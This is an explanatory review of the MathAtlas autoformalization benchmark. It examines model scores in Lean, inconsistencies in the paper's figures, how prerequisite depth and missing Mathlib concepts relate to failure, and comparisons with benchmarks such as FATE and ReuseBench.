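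They saw something similar when GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 outputs that compiled. Two other judge models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the rejections and attributed only four to translation errors. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had graded two translations differently although Lean could prove them equivalent. A fixed judge would limit scores on MathAtlas in the same way. If its sensitivity were 75%, a perfect translator would score 75%.

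## The scores, and whether they support "over 90%"

Patel and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each entity. The model received a prompt and the entity's text, and answered with Lean code. It could not run Lean, see error messages, search Mathlib or consult the rest of the textbook. Lean and the judge, CriticLean, then graded the answer.

All the experiments ran on a single Nvidia H200, a data-center chip. A run over the full benchmark took between one and ten hours, depending on the model. With about 43,000 scored items, even the slowest run averaged only about a second per item.

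### The models tested

Patel and colleagues tested eight models. Two are general-purpose models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The other six were trained specifically for statement formalization: Herald 7B, Kimina 7B, ATLAS 8B, Goedel 8B, Goedel 32B and ReForm 8B. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, which are its adjustable values.

OpenAI released both gpt-oss models in August 2025 for anyone to download. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, the larger one comes close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's proprietary models, on reasoning benchmarks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 92.5% on the 2025 AIME, a hard contest for strong high-school students, at the highest of three reasoning settings and 50.4% at the lowest. Patel and colleagues left most settings at their defaults,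 so their scores may understate what these models can do.

The specialized models all needed pairs of ordinary and Lean statements for training, and their developers got these in different ways. For the Herald model, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Herald*, had a language model translate Mathlib into ordinary language. Kimina's developers (April 2025) started with examples annotated by people and then used expert iteration, according to *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025). In each round of expert iteration, a model produces many translations, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those.

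In *ATLAS*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2025) collected 350 undergraduate concepts already in Mathlib, picked two at a time, and asked a language model to make up a theorem statement involving both. After ten rounds they had 300,000 pairs of informal and formal statements. They chose this method partly to avoid statements about concepts that Mathlib lacks, because they expected translation of those statements to fail.

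The Goedel formalizers came out of work on a prover. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of a sample of problems their earlier prover could not solve were wrongly formalized. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write 50,000 translations with its reasoning, and used these to start expert iteration. The resulting formalizer translated 228 of 300 competition problems correctly, compared with 161 for Kimina.

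ReForm, the newest of the eight, appeared in October 2025. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained it to write a Lean statement, criticize it, and revise it until the model finds no more faults. ReForm does this within one continuous output, so it can correct itself even in a test that allows only one attempt, but it cannot run Lean. A version trained on the same data without the self-criticism scored 59.1% on ProofNet, compared with 65.6% for ReForm 8B.

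### The scores

The table shows the results on the open split, the 70% of entities that Patel and colleagues could publish. The best scores on the full benchmark differ from these by less than one percentage point. For the gpt-oss models, the table shows the results for the prompt that scored highest.

| System | Correct | Compile rate | Faithful, of those that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statements** | | | |
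| ReForm 8B | 9.2% | 18.1% | 50.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.0% | 20.7% | 38.6% |
| Goedel 32B | 7.3% | 22.3% | 32.7% |
| Goedel 8B | 7.1% | 18.9% | 37.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 19.1% | 35.1% |
| ATLAS 8B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 16.9% |
| Kimina 7B | 2.2% | 27.1% | 8.1% |
| Herald 7B | 1.7% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| **Definitions** | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.0% | 27.4% | 62.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.0% | 19.9% | 60.3% |

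Kimina has the highest compile rate on statements and the second-lowest correctness. ReForm has a lower compile rate than six of the other seven systems but the highest correctness, because the judge accepted half of its statements that compiled. That fits how Chen and colleagues trained it to criticize its own translations, which can reveal a missing hypothesis but not whether a name exists in Lean.

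ReForm may also have had a small advantage with the judge. Chen and colleagues rewarded it during training when CriticLean-14B, a smaller version of the judge in MathAtlas, accepted its statements. When they graded four benchmarks with CriticLean-14B instead of another judge, ReForm 8B's average rose from 64.3% to 70.3%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5 barely changed. But Goedel 32B's average rose by about as much, from 50.1% to 56.5%. Human graders accepted 69.4% of ReForm 8B's ProofNet translations, the same share as CriticLean-14B, and 86.1% of its miniF2F translations, compared with CriticLean-14B's 92.2%. Any such bias would make ReForm's 9.8% too high, so it can't explain why the score is so low.

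All these systems had done far better on other tests. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports accuracies of 78% to 88% for Kimina on competition problems, but Kimina's correctness on the full MathAtlas was 2.3%. The drop is less surprising for Herald, which had reached only 22.5% on its developers' own set of graduate textbook statements.

ATLAS is more puzzling because Liu and colleagues also collected graduate-level statements, 2,500 of them, and reported a score of 65.5%. But they gave the model eight attempts at each statement and counted the statement as solved if any attempt was right. With 128 attempts, the score was 84.7%. Such scores measure whether the model produces a good translation at least once, and a user would still have to find it among the outputs. MathAtlas measures how often a single output is right, so the two kinds of score can differ widely even on the same material.

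### What better prompts achieved

Patel and colleagues tried four prompts with the gpt-oss models. The first contained only a short instruction. The second added worked examples, chosen at random from an existing collection of problems with Lean versions. The third had more detailed instructions to build missing background theory where necessary, and it allowed the model to answer with several Lean statements. The fourth used annotated examples of graduate-level mathematics. The table shows correctness on the open split.

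| Prompt | 20b, definitions | 120b, definitions | 20b, statements | 120b, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 4.6% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| With random examples | 7.7% | 13.8% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| With detailed instructions | 8.0% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| With graduate-level examples | 12.0% | 17.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |

The best prompt more than doubled both models' scores on definitions, but raised gpt-oss-120b's score on statements by only 1.3 points. For definitions, the share of gpt-oss-120b's outputs that compiled rose by 14.4 points and correctness rose by 10.6, so most of the additional code that compiled was also correct. For statements, the compile rate rose by 5.2 points, but only about a quarter of the additional code that compiled was correct. This suggests that examples can show a model what a definition looks like in Lean, which it may have seen less often than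 theorems, but help less with the meaning of a particular theorem.

The gains also show that a score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Nobody knows how much further a better prompt would raise the scores, although the last two steps added little for gpt-oss-120b on statements.

### Adding the preceding text

Many entities depend on something said earlier in the book, so Patel and colleagues also tried including in the prompt the text that comes just before the entity. They did this only with the gpt-oss models, because the specialized models had not been trained on such input.

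The scores went down. For the best model, correctness fell from 20.3% to 17.4% on definitions and from 10.5% to 8.6% on statements. Patel and colleagues think the extra text confused the models and call for more research on how to use it.

The result doesn't show that context is useless. A fixed window of preceding text can miss an assumption the model needs, and it includes many other theorems and remarks, which the model might mix into its answer or translate by mistake. A better test would use the links in MathAtlas to give the model only the definitions and equations that the entity relies on, but Patel and colleagues did not run this test.

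### In what sense the models were "state of the art"

Patel and colleagues call their baselines strong, and they were strong among models that anyone could download and run on one chip. ReForm 8B had beaten every other system in Chen and colleagues' comparison, including GPT-5. But the baselines did not include ReForm 32B, which averaged 72.7% on the same four benchmarks, more than eight points above the 8B version. They also did not include formalizers that can use tools, such as the one *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* introduced in October 2025, which checks its drafts while it works. Patel and colleagues mention other systems that break a statement into parts or look up its dependencies first. They describe the results as encouraging but the methods as expensive, and the code for two such systems had not been released.

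The larger omission is that Patel and colleagues tested no leading proprietary model on formalization. They used gpt-5.2 only as a judge, on 200 items. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level proofs in Lean published two months earlier, left out smaller open models to focus on the most capable ones. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 33.5%, while the best score for a model with public weights was 8.0%. Writing proofs is a different task, but a gap that large makes it risky to judge the strongest models by the open ones.

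Cost was probably one reason. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1.34 per problem in *FormalProofBench*. At that price, 43,000 items would cost about $58,000, though writing a statement should cost less than writing a proof. But a random sample of 1,000 statements would have been enough to measure a score near 10% to within about two points, and would have cost at most about $1,300.

The evidence is mixed on whether a proprietary model from 2025 would have done better. On Chen and colleagues' four benchmarks, which cover competition and undergraduate mathematics, GPT-5 averaged 42.4%, behind both Goedel models and ReForm. On the graduate algebra exercises of *Lean-GAP*, GPT-5 beat Goedel 32B on two measures. It produced at least one declaration that Lean accepted for 44.1% of the exercises, compared with 36.2% for Goedel 32B, and a judge model rated 45.1% of its files as faithful, compared with 24.3%.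 But every declaration compiled in 658 of Goedel 32B's exercises and only 577 of GPT-5's. The specialized models' advantage seems to shrink or disappear on graduate material, which most of them had seen little of in training.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test much closer to MathAtlas, in which models had one attempt, without tools, at formalizing each of 227 statements from university textbooks. Three specialized formalizers, including Herald and a Kimina model, got between 10.1% and 13.8% right. GPT-5.2 got 19.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.3%. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 83.3% with GPT-5.2 as the only judge.

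The newer models' compile rates, 94.3% and 96.0%, are just as striking, because they don't depend on a judge and neither model could run Lean. No system in MathAtlas got above 30%. The comparison is loose, because three of Zhang and colleagues' four public textbooks are for undergraduates and the new models may have seen all four in training. Herald and Kimina also scored several times higher there than on MathAtlas, so the MathAtlas items are probably harder. But a claim based on models that get 10% to 14% on one set is a poor fit for a model that gets 83% on it in a single attempt. The "over 90%" figure describes open models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody has published a MathAtlas score for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

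### The arithmetic behind "over 90%"

Patel and colleagues do not make the following calculations, which use their published figures.

ReForm 8B's 9.8% means that the best system failed on 90.2% of statements. The best system for definitions failed on 83.3%. MathAtlas has about 33,000 statements and 10,000 definitions, so using the best system for each type gives

(33,000 × 9.8% + 10,000 × 16.7%) / 43,000 = 11.4%.

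The failure rate on all scored tasks is then 88.6%. Using gpt-oss-120b's open-split scores for both types gives a failure rate of 89.9%. "Over 90%" is therefore accurate for theorem statements, exercises and examples, but not for the scored benchmark as a whole.

Even for statements, ReForm 8B's failure rate is only slightly above 90%. The annotators' samples suggest that about 92.8% of statements are valid. If ReForm 8B failed on all the invalid ones, its score on the valid ones would be 9.8 / 0.928 = 10.6%, and its failure rate on them would be 89.4%.

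The judge's errors could also change whether ReForm's failure rate is over 90%. Its correctness would reach 10% if 52.6% of its compiling statements were faithful, only about four percentage points more than the judge accepted.

The compile rates give a firmer lower limit on the failure rate because they don't depend on the judge. Kimina had the highest compile rate on statements, 27.3%, so every system failed on at least 72.7% of them. ReForm 8B failed on at least 81.0% of statements, and gpt-oss-120b failed on at least 71.5% of definitions.

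Some of those failures to compile may have trivial causes, such as a name that has changed since the model was trained. Lin and colleagues evaluated their prover on Lean 4.9, and MathAtlas used Lean 4.24. *Lean-GAP* gives a rough idea of how much this matters, because it classified the compile errors of five models that had one attempt. For Goedel 32B, about 41% of the errors involved a name or field that Lean did not recognize, including names the model had invented. In nearly all the rest, Lean could not establish that an object had the structure the statement required, such as that of a ring. Changes to Mathlib can cause these errors too, but many come from mistakes about the mathematics or about how Mathlib represents it. If the pattern is similar in MathAtlas, outdated names explain only a minority of the failures to compile.

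### Figures that disagree

The paper reports a score of 9.8% for ReForm, but ReForm's compile rate and faithfulness multiply to 9.2%, and rounding can't explain the gap. The same multiplication matches the reported score in all 22 rows of results for the open split, so this looks like an error in one number rather than a different way of calculating. If 9.2% is correct, ReForm failed on 90.8% of statements, and its failure rate would stay just above 90% after the adjustment for invalid items.

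The starting scores in the added-context experiment, which used only the gpt-oss models, are a bigger problem. They are 20.3% for definitions and 10.5% for statements, whereas the best scores elsewhere in the paper are 16.7% and 9.8%. If 10.5% were right, a general-purpose model would have beaten ReForm 8B on statements, and the best system's failure rate would be 89.5%.

Another result points to the higher figure for definitions. Patel and colleagues report that 27.9% of definitions with a match in Mathlib were correct, compared with 16.8% of those without one. The overall score has to lie between these two numbers, and 16.7% does not. A score of 20.3% would fit if about a third of the definitions had a match. The likeliest explanation is that parts of the text describe a different run from the one in the main tables. The paper also gives two lengths for the added context, 500 tokens where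 it describes the method and 300 where it reports the results. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Despite these discrepancies, the best score on statements stays between 9.2% and 10.5%. The tested systems failed on about nine in ten statements and did better on definitions. The published numbers don't show whether the exact failure rate was above or below 90%, or whether ReForm 8B or gpt-oss-120b did best on statements.

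## Why missing definitions and long chains of prerequisites matter

Patel and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of MathAtlas to the long chains of earlier concepts behind graduate-level results. Mathlib lacks many of these concepts. To state such a result in Lean, a model must find a formal version of each concept the result uses or write one, along with anything that concept needs in turn. If this explanation is right, models should succeed less often as the chains get longer.

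An entity's dependency tree links it to the definitions of the concepts it mentions, then to the definitions of the concepts those mention, and so on. The entity's dependency depth is the height of this tree, which is the number of links in its longest chain of prerequisites.

### Two theorems and their prerequisites

Proposition 15 appears to be the standard result that a Dedekind ring with only finitely many prime ideals is a principal ideal ring. One path down its tree of prerequisites might have nine links, leading to Dedekind rings, integrally closed domains, integral elements, monic polynomials, polynomials, rings, abelian groups, groups and finally binary operations.

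A model doesn't have to write any of these definitions, because Mathlib contains them all. It even contains the theorem, which appears on a page of its documentation called *Criteria under which a Dedekind domain is a PID*. The statement takes only a few lines:

```lean
theorem prop15 (R : Type) [CommRing R] [IsDedekindDomain R]
    (h : {I : Ideal R | I.IsPrime}.Finite) :
    IsPrincipalIdealRing R := by
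  sorry
```

The square brackets make R a commutative ring and a Dedekind domain, which is another name for a Dedekind ring. The hypothesis `h` says that the set of prime ideals is finite. A model that has learned the right names can write this without reasoning about monic polynomials.

By contrast, a model would have to write new definitions before it could state Corollary 3.A.24, which is about compact Kähler manifolds. The corollary compares two collections of differential forms, the objects that one integrates over curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The day before MathAtlas came out, *Formalizing de Rham cohomology* (Kudryashov and Lindauer, 2026) reported that differential forms on flat spaces were finished in Lean, but smooth forms on manifolds were still to come. A model would have to define those forms first, and then Kähler manifolds, whose usual definition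 involves such a form.

A concept that Mathlib lacks may already have been formalized elsewhere in Lean. In *Differential Geometry PRs*, an online discussion among Lean users, Steinitz and Rothgang (2026) talked about the differential forms missing from Mathlib. As Rothgang understood it, a separate project had already formalized them, and the remaining work was largely to move them into Mathlib. But a model that can import only Mathlib would have to formalize them from scratch.

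### Depth and correctness

The median depth in MathAtlas is 17 and the mean is 30, with a range from 0 to 80. Entities from books on Lie algebras or quantum groups have an average depth of about 50, compared with about 6 for those on set theory and logic.

Patel and colleagues plotted correctness against depth for ReForm 8B on statements and gpt-oss-120b on definitions. Both models did worse on deeper entities. The researchers compared the depths of the entities each model got right with the depths of those it got wrong, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The difference was significant (p < 0.001).

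With so many entities, even a small difference would be statistically significant on this test. ReForm 8B got about 3,200 of 33,000 statements right. For samples of that size, a gap of about 3.6 percentage points is enough for p = 0.001, as would be the case if 50% of the failures but 53.6% of the successes had a depth of 17 or less. The test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the trend, but it doesn't measure how much depth matters.

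### MA-Hard

The difference is larger on MA-Hard, the set with the deepest trees. It contains about 600 statements and 100 definitions from 14 subjects, mainly in areas such as algebraic geometry and Lie theory. Patel and colleagues report results for only two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each with worked examples in the prompt. The models got 2.1% and 2.6% right, or about 15 and 18 entities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no MA-Hard result for ReForm 8B, the best system on statements overall.

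The table compares gpt-oss-120b's results on MA-Hard with its results on the full benchmark when its prompt contained randomly chosen examples.

| Entities | Compile rate | Faithful, of those that compile | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All definitions | 24.2% | 57.0% | 13.8% |
| All statements | 16.8% | 43.5% | 7.3% |
| MA-Hard | 14.6% | 17.8% | 2.6% |

Correctness is lower on MA-Hard than on all statements mostly because faithfulness drops from 43.5% to 17.8%, while the compile rate drops only from 16.8% to 14.6%. If only the compile rate had fallen, correctness would have been 14.6% × 43.5% = 6.4%, compared with 16.8% × 17.8% = 3.0% if only faithfulness had fallen.

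About one in seven items in MA-Hard is a definition, and gpt-oss-120b does better on definitions than on statements. If the full benchmark had the same mix, the model's correctness there would be about 8.2%. Its correctness on MA-Hard is 2.6%, so the drop is slightly larger than the comparison with statements alone suggests.

Lean rejects a name it doesn't know, but a model can avoid this compile error by defining the missing concept itself. A definition that is too weak, or even empty, will still compile. Missing concepts may therefore not show up mainly as compile errors, which would produce the pattern in the table.

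Errors by the judge could also produce this result. CriticLean agreed with people on only 75% of the statements in MA-Align, and it may be worse at recognizing a correct formalization of an advanced concept that it has rarely seen. Only about 102 of gpt-oss-120b's outputs on MA-Hard compiled, so specialists could read them all and count how many the judge wrongly rejected.

### What else changes with depth

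Dependency depth counts concepts in textbooks, whether or not Mathlib has them. Proposition 15 could be deeper than a theorem about a recent, shallow concept that Mathlib lacks, yet be much easier to state. A better measure would count only the concepts in an entity's tree that have no match in Mathlib. MathAtlas contains the links and matches needed to estimate this, but Patel and colleagues do not report an estimate. They also define dependency mass, the number of different entities in the tree, but give results only for depth.

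Deep and shallow entities also tend to come from different fields. Lie theory has its own notation and conventions, and Mathlib covers some fields much better than others. A model might do badly on Lie theory for these reasons even if chain length made no difference. Comparing deep and shallow entities from the same textbook would remove much of this problem.

Then there are errors in the links. In the annotators' sample, 91% of the links were right. If errors are independent, the chance that all the links in a chain of 30 are right is

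0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. Depth depends only on object references, for which the figure was 92%, and that gives about 8%. A wrong link may do little harm if it leads to a similar concept. But because depth is the length of the longest path, one false link to a deep concept can make a shallow entity look deep. Choosing the 700 deepest entities probably favors entities with such links. On the other hand, about 16% of object references have no link at all, which makes some chains too short.

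These errors would usually weaken the measured relationship between depth and correctness rather than create a false one, so the trend is probably real. But it doesn't show that long chains cause the failures.

### Missing from Mathlib, or unfamiliar

In a more direct test, 27.9% of the definitions that Mathlib contains were formalized correctly, compared with 16.8% of those it lacks. Patel and colleagues used a chi-square test, which checks whether two proportions differ by more than chance would explain, and got p < 0.001. Both percentages seem to come from the run that scored 20.3% on definitions overall.

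Mathlib can contain a definition only if it also contains everything the definition depends on, so a model had no missing prerequisites to invent for the matched definitions. It still failed on 72.1% of them. If all definitions had been as easy as these, the score would have risen from 20.3% to 27.9%. Absence from Mathlib can therefore explain only a small part of the failures on definitions. There is no comparable figure for statements.

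Even the 11-point gap may have other causes. Patel and colleagues point out that Mathlib is probably in the training data of models like gpt-oss-120b, so a model may have memorized the formal definition. Contributors also built Mathlib from the bottom up, so its concepts are more elementary on average.

In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar definitions from that of mathematical difficulty. They took 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which builds concepts such as the natural numbers from scratch. They wrote an equivalent version of each exercise using Mathlib's definitions, then tested four provers, one of them in two settings, on both versions. With 128 attempts per exercise, the share of exercises the provers solved was about 26 percentage points lower in Tao's version than in the Mathlib version.

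The gap depended on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise used. The table shows the average share that the provers solved.

| Number of Tao's definitions needed | Tao's version | Mathlib version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| Ten or more | 6.4% | 53.4% |

The prompts contained all the definitions, so the provers did not have to invent any, but they had trouble using definitions they had not seen in training. Three general-purpose models had gaps of 13 to 23 points between their scores on the Mathlib versions and Tao's versions, all smaller than the provers' average gap. GPT-5.1, with eight attempts, solved 64.7% of the Mathlib versions and 52.0% of Tao's.

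Taylor and colleagues conclude that the problem is unfamiliar definitions rather than harder mathematics. This is only partly convincing, because proofs often take more work in Tao's version. One exercise asks for a proof by backwards induction, which goes from a number down to smaller ones. A prover can use Mathlib's existing facts about addition and order, but it has to prove some of them again for Tao's natural numbers. Goedel's 32B prover succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib and in none with Tao's definitions. Writing a statement would not involve this extra work, so unfamiliar definitions could matter less on MathAtlas.

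Still, specialized formalizers can fail completely outside Mathlib. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on LeanEuclidPlus, a Lean benchmark that doesn't use Mathlib's concepts. Goedel 32B, one of the models in MathAtlas, scored 0.0%. It was trained from Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model that scored 20.6%. The extra training on Mathlib-style statements seems to have removed an ability the model had.

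The strongest support for the role of prerequisites comes from *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a system that handles them first. Aria breaks a statement into a graph of the concepts the statement needs, finds as many as possible in Mathlib, and formalizes the rest, starting with the most basic. On a set of conjectures from homological algebra, Aria got 42.9% right, while every other model tested got 0%. On the algebra problems of FATE-X, it scored 44.0%, compared with 24.0% for the next best. Aria also revises its output repeatedly, so handling prerequisites first may not explain all of its advantage.

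Asking for the missing theory achieved much less on its own. The detailed prompt in MathAtlas made this request, which Cabannes later made to agents, but gpt-oss-120b's score on statements barely changed.

### Definitions from Wikipedia and research papers

An earlier study also found that models have trouble connecting a definition to the library it needs. *Formalizing Complex Mathematical Statements with LLMs* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025), a first version of *Autoformalization in the Wild*, tested how well three models could translate 56 definitions from Wikipedia and 30 from research papers into Isabelle/HOL. All the definitions concerned machine learning, a field where the researchers expected few concepts to be in formal libraries already. They counted how many translations the proof assistant accepted, which is equivalent to a compile rate and does not check meaning.

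GPT-4o succeeded on 5 of the 46 Wikipedia definitions in the test set (10.9%), 4 of the 30 from papers (13.3%), and 25.4% of miniF2F's competition problems. At least half of its outputs for definitions used a name that Isabelle couldn't find, compared with about a quarter for miniF2F. But some models did better on definitions. DeepSeekMath, a small model trained for mathematics, scored higher on both sets of definitions than on miniF2F, where it succeeded on 3.3% of problems. In MathAtlas, too, gpt-oss-120b scored higher on definitions than on statements.

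Often the concept was already in Isabelle's libraries, but GPT-4o had failed to import it. One of the definitions was the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that item i beats item j as pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ), where each p is a positive score. GPT-4o wrote the formula correctly but imported only Isabelle's basic library, which doesn't include the real numbers. When Zhang, Valentino and Freitas supplied suitable imports and changed nothing else, the success rate on the Wikipedia definitions rose from 10.9% to 34.8%.

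This mistake is easy to avoid in Lean, where one line imports all of Mathlib. A model still has to know what a concept is called in Mathlib, and giving it that information doesn't always help. When the prompt included relevant formal definitions from Isabelle's library, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 34.8% to 19.6%. Adding a short stretch of preceding text did not help the gpt-oss models in MathAtlas either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may use such material better.

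### Formalizing whole theories

One response to missing concepts is to stop treating theorems as separate translation tasks. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a system for building Lean theories from mathematical literature, uses logical notation to explain the difference. Γ is the formal context, meaning the definitions and results already available, and τ is the formal statement. Provers start with both, while statement formalization systems usually start with only Γ. For Corollary 3.A.24, someone has to extend Γ before τ can be written.

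Min and colleagues argue that research should move from formalizing single statements to what they call theory-level autoformalization, which aims to produce a complete library for a field, including axioms, definitions, notation, lemmas, theorems and proofs. They illustrate this with Euclidean geometry, which they arrange in layers. The lowest layer contains basic objects and relations, such as points and lying on the same side of a line. The next layers add angles and triangles, then notation and useful lemmas, and finally the theorems. The best method they knew of formalized 71.4% of the theorem statements correctly, but people had built all the layers below the theorems.

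Min and colleagues answer three objections. Some researchers think formalization is unnecessary because models already reason well in ordinary language, as they showed at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Min and colleagues reply that a long proof is hard to read in any language, but a computer can check a formal one. People and AI systems can then build on each other's work without reading every line.

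Someone has to write a formal statement before a prover can prove it, so formalization matters even to those who would rather put the effort into proving theorems. In hardware verification, for instance, existing tools already handle most of the proving, and the bottleneck is writing down what a design should do.

The third objection is that translating one statement at a time already works. In 2025 the company Math Inc. used an AI system to formalize a strong version of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Human experts had written a blueprint, a detailed plan that divided the work into small lemmas, and the system formalized them in order. Min and colleagues respond that the project relied on the complex analysis already in Mathlib, and that writing such blueprints takes experts a lot of time. This reply is persuasive for fields that Mathlib barely covers, but translating single statements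 remains a sensible task in a field like commutative algebra, where Mathlib already has most of the prerequisite definitions.

They also complained that no benchmark existed for whole theories. Within months, in June 2026, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* introduced one with 1,271 tasks. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with ReuseBench.

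ReuseBench has eight theories whose central concepts are missing from Mathlib, although Mathlib contains their prerequisites. Five recent models, working as agents, wrote the definitions for each theory. GPT 5.6 Sol then tried to state later results using those definitions, from basic properties to research-level theorems. Pan and colleagues counted a set of definitions as successful only if none of the later statements required a workaround.

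The models' success rates ranged from 25% to 50% with the textbooks' own wording. When the wording made hidden assumptions and edge cases explicit, the average rose from 40% to 77.5%, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded every time. The concepts were missing from Mathlib in both cases, so much of the difficulty came from what the textbooks left unstated. However, the rewriting drew on knowledge of the later results, which an agent starting a new theory would not have. Problems also did not keep increasing as results became more advanced. With the original wording, they affected 15.0% of statements at the level of textbook exercises and 12.8% at research level.

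Definitions that are good enough for one theorem can also be useless for the next. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had an agent prove Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. They wrote the statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, and gave the agent a textbook proof. The agent produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines and introduced 62 new definitions. One of them, a Lean expert, judged that only one of these definitions was well made. Another was just a name for the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which is shorter to write out and easier for Lean's automation to handle without the name. After a detailed review, the agent improved its theorem statements and file structure, but not its definitions.

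## Whether failure in Lean shows a failure of mathematics

A model could state and prove Proposition 15 in words but fail to formalize it because it uses the wrong Mathlib name for a principal ideal ring. Another model could use all the right names but leave out the requirement that there be finitely many prime ideals. MathAtlas would count both answers as wrong, so we can't tell from a low score whether a model lacked the mathematical knowledge, reasoned badly, or couldn't write the mathematics in Lean.

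The separate figures for compiling and faithfulness help only a little in distinguishing mathematical errors from errors in using Lean. Code may fail to compile because of a mathematical mistake, such as treating an object as a ring when it isn't one, and a translation may be unfaithful because of a quirk of Mathlib. For example, the agent's mistranslation of the claim about sets of matrices may have resulted from unfamiliarity with how Mathlib treats inverses, not from misunderstanding the claim.

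Several other benchmarks come closer to separating these abilities. In their Lean task, the model completes a proof of a formal statement that experts have written or checked.

### Correct in words, wrong in Lean

In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on two sets of 100 algebra problems. FATE-H is at the level of honors or graduate courses, and FATE-X is at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Each model had 64 attempts at every problem without running Lean, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked. The best models, OpenAI's o3 and the specialized DeepSeek-Prover-V2, each solved 3% of FATE-H. No model solved any FATE-X problem.

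Most of the models worked out a proof in ordinary language before writing any Lean, without being told to. This let Jiang and colleagues grade the two stages separately for four of the models. Experts judged the ordinary-language proof from one attempt, and Lean checked the formal proofs from all 64 attempts.

| Model | FATE-H, in words | FATE-H, in Lean | FATE-X, in words | FATE-X, in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
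| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, and the other three are specialized provers. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who had two and a half hours for five problems, solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well when it wrote its proofs in natural language, but it produced no valid Lean proof.

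Having to write Lean may have made DeepSeek-R1's mathematics worse. Its accuracy on FATE-X rose from 33% to 43% when the prompt left out the Lean statement and asked only for a written proof. FATE-X has only 100 problems, so chance could explain the difference.

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang et al., June 2026) found a similar gap in mathematical analysis. It tested models on 100 undergraduate problems and 100 from doctoral qualifying exams, again without letting them run Lean. With eight attempts per problem, GPT-5.5 had the best undergraduate score, 16%, and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the best doctoral score, 5%. The model gpt-oss-120b, which had the best score on definitions in MathAtlas, got 0.5% and 0%.

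Pu and colleagues also asked three models for written proofs, with one attempt per problem. GLM-5.1 wrote 90 correct proofs at the undergraduate level and 75 at the doctoral level. In Lean, with 32 attempts per problem, it produced one undergraduate proof and no doctoral ones. GPT-5.5 graded the written proofs, so these counts are less reliable than the experts' grades in FATE. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote fewer correct proofs than GLM-5.1 (85 and 66) but did better in Lean, so models can rank differently in Lean than in written proofs.

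### What went wrong in the Lean code

Jiang and colleagues examined the FATE-H attempts in which the written proof was correct but the Lean proof failed, 71 from DeepSeek-R1 and 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Most contained several kinds of error.

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused a Mathlib theorem or definition | 70 of 71 | 35 of 39 |
| Misunderstood Lean's syntax, types or proof structure | 70 of 71 | 36 of 39 |
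| Changed the opening lines of the file | 63 of 71 | not counted |
| Other general faults, such as a leftover `sorry` | 18 of 71 | 19 of 39 |
| Departed from its own written proof | 0 of 71 | 3 of 39 |

The Lean code almost always followed the correct argument, so the models had not lost track of the mathematics when writing the code. Some failures show little even about the models' knowledge of Lean. For example, DeepSeek-R1 changed the opening lines in 63 attempts, which is mostly a failure to follow instructions.

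In analysis, too, invented Mathlib names and unfinished proofs were the most common problems. Models also confused the real numbers with the extended nonnegative reals, a type that includes infinity and that Mathlib uses for measures. On the doctoral problems, most of the sampled failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro were unfinished proofs. These are harder to interpret, because a model may leave a gap when it can't express a step in Lean or when it doesn't know how to prove it.

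If models mainly lack the right names, a better search engine should help. Xu, Gu and colleagues built one in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026). It starts from Mathlib results similar to the target theorem and follows their dependencies, so it can find useful lemmas that share few words with the theorem. On three sets of problems, including FATE-H, it improved a prover's success rate by as much as 40%. But the search engine supplied mathematical help as well as names, because a list of relevant lemmas can suggest how the proof should go.

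### Knowledge, reasoning and Lean compared

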